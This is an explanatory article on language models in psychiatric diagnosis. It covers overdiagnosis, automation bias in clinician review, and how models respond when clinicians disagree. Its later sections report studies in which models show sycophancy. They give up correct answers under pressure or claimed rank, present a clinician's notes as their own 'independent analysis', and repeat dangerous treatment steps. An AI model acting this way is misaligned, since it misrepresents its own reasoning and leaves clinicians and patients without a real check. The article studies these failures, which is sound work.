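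The researchers then used decision trees that experts had written to tell similar disorders apart. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions when used without structured* that they turned each tree into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. The model answered each question from the case, and the answers led step by step to a possible diagnosis. The share of suggested diagnoses that were correct rose to 65.3%, while the share of true diagnoses found fell only slightly, to 70.9%. The researchers had to reword some questions because the models misread clinical terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person having them and is important for recognizing OCD.

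Newer models overdiagnose less. A follow-up study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 106 cases from the same book. OpenAI's o3-pro, which works through a problem before answering, did best. Without any decision tree, it found 82% of the true diagnoses, and 76% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. Still, every model gave at least one diagnosis in the one case where the right answer was no diagnosis.

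The researchers also added a review step, in which they presented the model's diagnoses in pairs and asked whether both were necessary or one explained the other better. This raised the share of correct labels for all four models. But the published question includes only the names of the two diagnoses, not the case. For Ruth, the model would have to choose OCD, PTSD or both from general knowledge of the disorders, without the date her checking began.

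A decision tree could include that date and branch on whether the checking began before the assault. But someone would first have to ask Ruth. This problem doesn't show up in the teaching cases because the relevant facts were already included. Sarma told Dolan that he would expect much worse performance in the real world.

### Risk scales and the record of statistical prediction

In suicide prevention, official guidance in England favours narrative assessment over scores. *Self-harm* (2024), a guideline first issued in 2022 by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), says that professionals should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They also should not sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Instead, a mental health professional should explore why the person self-harmed,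 treat each episode in its own right and write a risk formulation. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) describes risk formulation as combining the risk factors into a "meaningful narrative" that informs the treatment plan.

The NICE committee thought the tools predicted too poorly to be useful. Its members had also seen services withhold some treatments from people who were not rated high-risk. They worried that a fixed category would lead staff to miss new dangers. NHS England has since extended the advice to all mental health practitioners in England, whether or not the patient has self-harmed. It emphasizes that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It also reports that 80% of people in contact with UK mental health services who die by suicide had been rated as low or no risk at their last contact.

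The ratings may be informative despite that figure. Suppose services rate 95% of patients as low or no risk, and these patients account for 80% of the suicides. The other 5% then account for 20%, so their individual risk is nearly five times that of the lower-rated patients. But a service that helped only the high-risk group would miss four out of five of the people who died.

The evidence behind the guidance is thin, as NICE acknowledges. Its reviewers found no studies that compared risk assessment, with or without a formulation, against no assessment. The two studies they included compared assessments by different kinds of staff and mostly found no difference. The committee relied largely on its own experience. It also decided against recommending further research, even on machine learning, because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

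Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that such firm advice needed better support. NICE asked only what happens to patients when services use a tool, which excluded a large body of research on how accurately the tools predict. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that denial of care is a serious concern, but say nobody has shown it to be more common with tools than without them. They also object that NHS England extended the advice to a wider group of patients without a new evidence review. Fazel helped develop some of the prediction tools the article cites, but the two oppose using such tools before researchers have validated them and measured their effect on care.

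In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with fixed formulas as ways of combining information about a person. He reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as academic success and reoffending on parole, and the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

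Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which complicates the case for narrative assessment. An interview can reveal the decisive fact, but it can also reveal a vivid one that clinicians weigh above everything else, as many did with the assault in Wislocki's experiment.

Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight because he goes every week, but he has just broken his leg, it makes sense to ignore the formula. Ruth's history of rituals might be such an exception if the software had no information about it. But a clinician may see exceptions where there are none.

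The research on statistical prediction and the UK guidance are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a formula can predict better than a clinician and still be too inaccurate to decide who gets care. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, for example, most high-risk flags were false alarms. The simpler scales that hospitals use after self-harm may not even predict better than clinicians. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* summarizes research in which most of these scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of risk, and some did considerably worse.

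The UK guidance's best argument for a formulation is that people who have harmed themselves need help whatever their score, and that a conversation about what makes them more or less safe is more useful for planning that help than a risk category. The guidance doesn't show that a formulation predicts or prevents suicide better than a score.

Psychiatric diagnosis is harder to judge by Meehl's standard, because there is often no recorded event to check it against. His work was about how to combine information, which someone still has to collect. The decision trees in the first experiment by Sarma and colleagues separate these steps in a similar way, with the model extracting facts from the case and fixed rules combining them. For Ruth, this suggests an open interview to find out when each symptom began and why she checks, followed by the diagnostic criteria for each disorder, one at a time.

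### What software can do with a patient's account

Software could help to collect and preserve what patients say, but an automatic summary can lose or distort it. Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, used automated rules to screen 139 summaries of Korean counseling sessions. A language model had written the summaries, and the rules compared them with the transcripts and with reference summaries. At least one rule flagged 127 of them, or 91.4%. Among other problems, the rules flagged:

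- 57 summaries for clinical or risk-related keywords that appeared in neither the transcript nor the reference summary
- 44 for overdiagnostic wording, such as stating a diagnosis with too much certainty
- 21 for leaving out keywords about trauma or violence
- 8 for leaving out keywords about self-harm or suicide.

Yang and Ha stress that the flags are not confirmed errors. No clinician checked them, and a summary that described an assault in different words might count as an omission. The most common flag, on 76 summaries, was for medicalized wording, which included language about patients or treatment. The model was also far smaller than current ones. For these reasons, the 91.4% figure is weak evidence of how often a modern system makes a harmful mistake. The trauma figure, however, is a share of all 139 summaries, including any from sessions where nobody mentioned trauma, so the rate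 among the relevant sessions may be higher.

The safest use of software is to record what Ruth says and quote it. The phrase "hypervigilance since assault" is already an interpretation of her behavior. It would be better to quote the sentence where she mentioned the locks and link to that part of the conversation. Yang and Ha likewise recommend that developers let clinicians check a summary against its source. NHS England wants record systems to accept narrative entries and give staff access to earlier ones so that patients don't have to repeat themselves, which might spare Ruth from having to describe the assault again.

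Software can also check for missing facts without choosing a diagnosis. *MentalBench* notes that patients' information is often incomplete or selective. In Ruth's case, the software might point out that nobody has asked when the checking began or whether she has nightmares about the assault. If she told the chatbot that the checking "started last year" and later told her practitioner that she has done it since she was nineteen, the software could show the two statements side by side. It shouldn't pick one, because Ruth may have meant that the checking became unbearable last year.

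Any diagnosis the system infers should go in a separate field, labeled as the software's suggestion and shown with the statements that support it. If the summary mentions "trauma-related checking", the next clinician can't tell whether Ruth or the model made that connection. This is a realistic worry because Drożdż and colleagues found that when a transcript was vague, models tended to supply their own interpretation, while some clinicians noted that information was missing.

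Yang and Ha would hold every AI-written summary until a clinician has reviewed it. In their worked example, the approved version is the only summary that enters the final record. Ruth's own words should stay in the record too. If a hurried clinician approves a summary that attributes everything to the assault, the next clinician can still read that she started checking at nineteen.

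## Does clinician review catch the system's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of a system's mistakes, accept many others and replace some correct answers with wrong ones. Review can therefore leave more errors than the system made. The evidence from mental health comes mostly from a few experiments with written cases. General medicine has more randomized trials, but its diagnoses are easier to check.

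### Wrong advice in mental health care

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how 220 American clinicians, 89% of whom worked in psychiatry, responded to good and bad advice about antidepressants. The experiment dates from 2019 and its technology is now outdated, but it is still one of the few that gave psychiatrists wrong advice.

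Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios about invented patients with depression. Five scenarios came without advice and twelve came with a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had actually written the recommendations and made one in three wrong. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The clinicians' average scores were as follows:

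| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, explained by four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |

Correct advice raised clinicians' scores by an amount small enough to be chance, while wrong advice lowered them by too much to be chance. If we take the averages at face value, the advice had to be right about 68% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. It was right 67% of the time, and clinicians who received it scored 0.356 overall, almost the same as they scored without it. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting the first recommendation every time.

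The clinicians' low scores suggest that they and the experts disagreed about good prescribing, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion. But rejecting the advice was not a sign of good judgment. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but clinicians with greater familiarity tended to score lower.

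In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 pediatric clinicians and trainees to read four children's records each and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software suggested a diagnosis and underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria. Participants made the right decision 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

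When the software was wrong, participants were right in only 4 of 10 decisions. Fully trained clinicians made all four correct decisions, while trainees were wrong every time. When the software was right, participants were wrong in 12 of 32 decisions, and fully trained clinicians did slightly worse than trainees. Participants were about equally confident whether the software was right or wrong.

In one case, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the record stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of the six people who saw this suggestion made the wrong decision. Three of the six who read the record without the software were also wrong, so careless reading probably explains some of the errors. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that a reviewer has read the whole record.

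### Trials in general medicine

The clearest test of whether training protects doctors from automation bias comes from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

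Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, a gap of 18 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

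Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the results can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Even without planted errors, doctors often fail to benefit from a good model. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors who could use a model scored only two points higher than doctors without it, and well below the model alone.

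Clinicians and software work well together on some tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The paper concludes that the benefit of AI is clearest when the task is to detect something specific, and that the evidence of harm comes mainly from small or weakly designed studies. Psychiatric diagnosis is much more like the open-ended reasoning in Goh and colleagues' cases than like looking for a tumor.

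### Why reviewers miss errors

The first reason is anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may stop considering less obvious diagnoses once a system has offered a plausible one, and may examine an answer less closely if it matches what they already suspect. Both could happen with Ruth, since the assault and the report suggest the same diagnosis.

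*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias: clinicians act on wrong advice, or they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Ruth's practitioner could make both errors by accepting a PTSD diagnosis and never asking about OCD. Reviewers probably find the missing question harder to notice, because an omission doesn't put anything false on the screen.

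Time pressure makes this worse. AHRQ notes that services often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully for their workload to fall. A practitioner with two hours to clear a queue of 40 held diagnoses has three minutes for each, which is enough time to check that the report is coherent but not to call Ruth and ask when her rituals began.

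Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the antidepressant experiment, scores were worst when wrong advice appeared alongside facts from the patient's history. A reviewer who checked those facts would have found them all true. Ruth's report could likewise justify a PTSD diagnosis by listing the assault, the avoidance, the poor sleep and the checking of the locks. The error would be in what the list omits, and a reviewer reading a fluent report would have no reason to look for omissions.

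Reviewers also become less alert when errors are rare. If 1 answer in 25 is wrong, a reviewer will usually see many correct answers in a row and may start to approve them automatically. This is probably not the main problem in psychiatric diagnosis yet, since even recent models often pick the wrong disorder. But experiments in which the system is wrong in a third or half of cases may overstate how alert reviewers would be with a more accurate system.

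Finally, experience may not correct a reviewer's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI system had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient had recovered, yet they generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, physicians also failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

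Psychiatrists get much slower and less clear feedback than this. If Ruth's trauma therapy doesn't stop her checking, her practitioner could conclude that the PTSD is severe, that the therapy needs more time or that Ruth isn't doing the exercises, none of which would be evidence against the original diagnosis.

### How many errors are left after review?

Suppose a system diagnoses 200 patients and gets 36 of them wrong. Reviewers correct half of those errors, which leaves 18. They also wrongly overturn 5% of the 164 correct diagnoses, which adds about 8 errors. Review therefore reduces errors from 36 to about 26, a little over a quarter.

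This result is sensitive to all three numbers, as the following invented variations show:

| | Errors before review | Share of errors corrected | Share of correct answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 36 | 50% | 5% | 26 |
| Hurried reviewers | 36 | 20% | 5% | 37 |
| Overconfident reviewers | 36 | 50% | 15% | 43 |
| Worse system | 72 | 50% | 5% | 42 |
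| Better system | 8 | 50% | 5% | 14 |

Review does harm in three of the five rows. The last of these is the least intuitive, because the reviewers are as good as in the original example. The system makes so few errors that the reviewers have little to correct, but they still overturn 5% of its correct answers, and there are now more of those. If a service improves its software and keeps the same review process, review could therefore start to make the results worse.

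The general rule is that review reduces errors only if

share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct answers overturned > correct answers ÷ errors.

In the original example, the right-hand side is 164 ÷ 36, or about 4.6, so reviewers must be at least 4.6 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to make a correct one wrong. With the better system, they must be at least 24 times as likely.

Realistic figures are hard to give. In the autism study, participants made the right decision in 40% of the cases where the software was wrong and the wrong decision in 37.5% of those where it was right. Those rates would leave about 83 errors among our 200 patients. This isn't a forecast, since the study was small and its participants often made mistakes without the software too. Clinicians can do much better when they have a good way to check. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious disease consultations,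 cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from automated heart readings. They presumably caught most of the rest by looking at the trace themselves.

An overall improvement can also hide harm to patients with vulnerable histories. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have OCD and a past assault, as Ruth might, and that the assault misleads reviewers:

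| | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patients with OCD and a past assault | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 180 other patients | 30 | 17 | 4 | 17 |
| All 200 patients | 36 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The totals match the original example, so review would seem to the service to be working. But the 20 patients whose histories seemed to call for extra care now have 50% more errors. These numbers are invented, although Wislocki's experiment makes the pattern plausible. A service could detect this pattern only by counting corrections and wrongly overturned answers separately for such patients.

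The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not. A service might reasonably accept several unnecessary appointments to avoid missing one person in immediate danger. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who spots a wrong label replaces it with the right one. If Ruth's practitioner rejects PTSD and writes "generalized anxiety", the record still contains an error.

### Asking the clinician to judge first

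Two experiments tested having clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, which might help if anchoring is the problem. Neither strongly supports the practice.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared seeing the AI's analysis first with seeing it second, among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

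This trial provides little evidence about how physicians handle wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the model was accurate enough that physicians usually gained by agreeing with it. Still, when physicians judged first and then consulted the AI, their score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. All six participants who departed from the instructions were in the group that was supposed to judge first. Busy clinicians might well skip that step more often.

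The second experiment is about mental health in primary care. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, described a patient with possible depression or ADHD to 420 physicians. The physicians first said whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral. They then saw a recommendation from an AI tool and made a final decision.

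Among physicians who were initially against treatment, 67% changed their minds when the tool recommended it, compared with 22% of those initially in favor when the tool advised against it. Committing to an answer first didn't stop physicians from following the tool, especially when it recommended treatment. The cases had no right answer, so some of these changes may have been improvements. Some may also have been noise, since 18% of the physicians who were initially against treatment switched even when the tool also advised against it.

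Only 27% of the physicians whom the tool had advised to treat against their first judgment said they would have decided differently without it. This is a good reason to record first judgments, even if recording them doesn't prevent errors. Clinicians may not remember or admit that the software changed their minds, but a service that keeps both the first and final judgments can count the changes and check a sample of them.

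If Ruth's practitioner made a diagnosis before reading the software's report, the report would not influence it, but knowing about the assault still could. The practitioner might write down "PTSD" and then find that the software had given the same diagnosis.

### Showing evidence and asking for reasons

Another proposal is to show clinicians the system's evidence before its answer, so that they can reason from the facts. Trainees using the autism software saw the underlined sentences and the suggested diagnosis together, and they still followed the wrong answers. That setup did not test whether showing the evidence first would help.

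Results from radiology are more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, while others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone and also outperformed the other two formats.

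Seeing the reasoning didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, though. They followed about 30% of these with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with a single answer. When a ranked list put a wrong diagnosis first, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because each format produced only a handful of wrong diagnoses, and not always on the same cases. They are still a reason to be wary of intake reports like Ruth's, which rank the likely problems. A list of alternatives may not make clinicians any more critical of the item at the top, even though it looks cautious.

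A radiologist can also compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, but Ruth's practitioner has only what she has said so far, which doesn't include the date. There is still no direct evidence that showing psychiatric clinicians the evidence first reduces errors.

The case for making clinicians give a reason whenever they agree with the system is also mostly theoretical. This technique, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is meant to interrupt automatic approval. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that combined it with wrong AI suggestions, but the decisions were about nutrition.

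Many existing systems ask clinicians for a reason only when they disagree with the AI, which makes agreeing easier. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites evidence that such prompts reduced inappropriate prescribing, which makes sense if the software is usually right. In the paper's own simulation of psychologists diagnosing depression and PTSD, a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23%. But no real psychologists took part, and the simulation's rules converted weakly supported disagreements into acceptance. Higher acceptance also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

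Requiring clinicians to give a reason could easily become a formality. When Leroy and colleagues asked participants to list the evidence for their decisions, at least one used ChatGPT to help find it. A narrow question, such as the one suggested earlier about when each symptom began, would be harder to answer by copying the report.

### Warning lights, second readers and planted cases

The remedy with the best experimental support is a warning about the particular case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial in general medicine. As in the earlier trial, physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, this time version 5.1. All 72 physicians received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the cases.

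Half the physicians also received a nudge, a cue that steers a decision without restricting it. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light color (red, yellow or green). Each rating was based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

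This is a worthwhile gain, but the warning gave physicians new information as well as a reason to pay attention, because three other models had in effect checked the recommendation. That check should work well for errors that researchers have planted in one model's output, since the other models have no reason to make the same ones. But models may share real errors. Nearly all the models Drożdż and colleagues tested missed the narcissistic patients, so a warning light based on three of them would probably have reassured the clinician. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little.

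The same reasoning applies to using a model as a second reader. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians and ten models rated symptoms in three simulated psychiatric interviews. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while models more often rated a symptom as impossible to assess. When two clinicians disagreed, using a model to settle the disagreement gave more accurate ratings than picking one clinician's rating at random. The researchers simulated this step afterwards, so no clinician had to accept or reject the model's rating. The step also wouldn't catch cases where both clinicians made the same mistake.

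Researchers routinely use planted test cases to measure automation bias, but no trial seems to have tested whether they improve clinical review. A service would add fictional records with known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers caught. This might keep reviewers alert, and it would measure the first rate in the calculation above. Fictional records with correct answers would measure the second rate. A service would need about 100 planted errors to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, so it would have to pool results across reviewers or collect them over many months.

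Psychiatric test cases also need an answer that experts agree on, which favors clear cases, such as a patient whose rituals plainly began years before an assault. A reviewer who does well on those may still fail on ambiguous ones. The reviewer also can't call a fictional patient, so planted records can test whether Ruth's practitioner would notice a date in the notes, but not whether she would think to ask the patient for a date that nobody had recorded.

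## Should the system change its answer when a clinician disagrees?

A system should leave the decision with the clinician, but it should change its own answer only when the clinician adds evidence. Yielding the decision and changing the answer are easy to confuse because both look like deference. Suppose the system suggests OCD for Ruth and her clinician insists on PTSD. The clinician's authority requires the system to let PTSD go into her record as the diagnosis and trauma therapy begin, but it doesn't require the system to put PTSD first in its own report.

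Changing the system's assessment does harm that deferring to the clinician's decision doesn't. If the report still lists OCD after the practitioner diagnoses PTSD, the next clinician sees the disagreement and has a reason to ask about it. If the system has changed its assessment to PTSD, it no longer provides a check, but the next clinician may treat the agreement as confirmation because nothing in the record shows that the software copied the practitioner's diagnosis.

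A system that never changes its answer is also a poor check, because it will sometimes be wrong and the clinician will sometimes know why. The system therefore needs to tell good objections from bad ones. Most of the evidence comes from general medicine, and it suggests that many models can't do this reliably.

### What a model takes from a clinician's notes

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran the most detailed test. They used 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, only two of them psychiatric. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

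- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's recommended next steps.
- The model saw a misleading version of that input. The researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

The instructions told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

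Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 57% of the time on its own and 27% after misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected.

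The average gain may come partly from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer, and Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The average drop of 5.4 points is probably smaller than a confident, mistaken clinician could cause, because the misleading list only left out the correct diagnosis and nobody argued for a wrong one.

Lopez and colleagues call the underlying problem content steering, in which a model presents a clinician's suggestions as part of its own independent analysis. They measured it by comparing the model's answers with and without the clinician's input. For example, if a model names 40% of the clinician's diagnoses alone and 65% after reading them, the steering effect is 25 percentage points. With expert input, the effect ranged from 11 to 49 points for diagnoses and from 7 to 53 points for next steps.

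Content steering is related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Clinicians can often notice sycophancy, such as when a model suddenly switches to their view. It is much harder for them to notice that a list headed "independent analysis" came partly from their own notes.

Models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning.

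The same thing happens with real physicians' notes. Everett and colleagues' trial compared having the physician go first with having the AI go first. The AI was supposed to analyze each case independently even when the physician had gone first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did.

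Lopez and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the answers of physicians in that trial who had missed the diagnosis. These were available for five cases, and in three of them the physicians' mistakes made no difference. In the worst of the five, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs without the physicians' answers and in 2% with them. If Ruth's practitioner pastes in notes that discuss the assault but not OCD, the system's supposedly independent list might omit OCD too.

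### Conformist and dogmatic models

Lopez and colleagues also tested open disagreement by having each model choose a final diagnosis and then having a simulated clinician argue against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right, giving five supporting reasons each time.

The paper defines corrigibility as the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected after a correct challenge, and resilience as the share of initially correct answers that it kept after a wrong challenge. An ideal system would score 100% on both. AI safety researchers usually use "corrigibility" more broadly, for a system that doesn't resist correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it.

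The first two columns below are rates from the paper. The other three apply those rates to 100 invented disagreements in which either the clinician or the model is right, and show how many of the model's final answers would be correct.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Clinician right in 20 | Clinician right in 50 | Clinician right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.0% | 22 | 52 | 81 |
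| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 39 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 61 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 77 | 53 | 28 |

GPT-4o and Llama almost always adopt the clinician's answer, so they are right about as often as the clinician is. The two models with reasoning mostly keep their own answers. GPT-5 without reasoning does best when the model and the clinician are equally likely to be right, but it still gives up nearly half of its correct answers.

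A system's change of answer should reassure a clinician only to the extent that it happens more often when the clinician is right. GPT-4o switched in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely switched, but it did so about four times as often when the clinician was right, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

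This makes a dogmatic model look less bad than it does in the table, provided that it only advises. If Ruth's practitioner is right and the software keeps repeating "OCD", the practitioner can overrule it and still give Ruth the right treatment. The repeated answer may waste time or lead the practitioner to abandon a correct diagnosis, but a conformist model provides no check when the practitioner is wrong.

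Whether a model changes its answer also depends on which diagnosis the clinician proposes and whether they give reasons. Nearly all the models resisted weak alternatives better than plausible ones, but GPT-4o still accepted 79% of the weakest, which no expert would have listed. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct answer more often when the clinician gave reasons (46%) than when the clinician simply named another diagnosis (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often when the clinician gave reasons (43%) than when they didn't (74%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative, although they didn't test this.

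*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in five other models that answered factual medical questions. The models gave up a correct answer 8.7% of the time when a user challenged it without evidence and 5.7% of the time when the user cited several fake sources. The odds of giving in were also 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson, though both rates were fairly low, at 9% and 5%.

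A model can be much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the person questioning it claims a senior rank. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical exam questions under three rounds of pressure. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user only kept asking it to check them, and 96% when the user posed as the chief of medicine.

Xiao and colleagues then trained small models on examples of holding firm. One, a version of Llama 3.1, abandoned 98% of its correct answers before the training and 0.2% afterwards. But models trained this way corrected a wrong answer only 60% of the time when the researchers gave them valid evidence against it. Models trained with a rival method did so 98% of the time, but did much worse on a combined measure of accepting corrections and resisting pressure. It seems hard to train a model to resist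 pressure without also making it more likely to reject valid corrections.

### Five psychiatrists and a child's drawing

The main experiment on this problem in psychiatry is Shoval, Gigi and colleagues' *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (2025). They modeled it on experiments from the 1950s in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the group.

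Shoval and colleagues tested GPT-4o in September 2024 on three multiple-choice tasks. It had to match a circle to one of three others, identify a brain tumor on a scan, and judge a child's mental state from a drawing of a house. Under full pressure, the researchers first told the model, one person at a time, that five other people had all chosen the same wrong answer. For the drawing, these people were "licensed psychiatrists". Under partial pressure, one of the five gave the right answer. The model made ten attempts at each combination:

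| Task | No pressure | Partial pressure | Full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 of 10 correct | 8 | 5 |
| Brain tumor | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Child's drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 100% | 60% | 30% |

In the psychiatric task, the model went from always right to always wrong, and a single dissenting psychiatrist didn't help. Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty. That would be a problem for psychiatry, where uncertainty is normal, but the evidence is thin. The model attempted each task ten times, and under full pressure its scores on the circles and the tumor differed by only one answer, so the trend depends almost entirely on the drawing.

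Another weakness is that the correct answer in the published prompts was option A for all three tasks, so a model that habitually chose the first option would have seemed perfectly accurate when it was not under pressure. Responses to the drawing are also weak evidence of how a model would handle an interview or a health record.

A more fundamental problem with counting the psychiatric answers as failures is that the right answers came from expert consensus, and five psychiatrists who unanimously disagree are evidence that the consensus might be wrong. A sensible human colleague might also reconsider. The prompt allowed only a single letter in reply, so the model couldn't report both that the drawing suggested depression and that five psychiatrists disagreed. It had to merge its own reading with theirs, which a clinical system should avoid.

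### Newer models

GPT-4o did worst or nearly worst in most of these experiments, and it is now an old model. Lopez and colleagues ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since released models newer than any they used. Newer models seem less likely to adopt a specific wrong diagnosis, but disagreement can still make their answers less stable.

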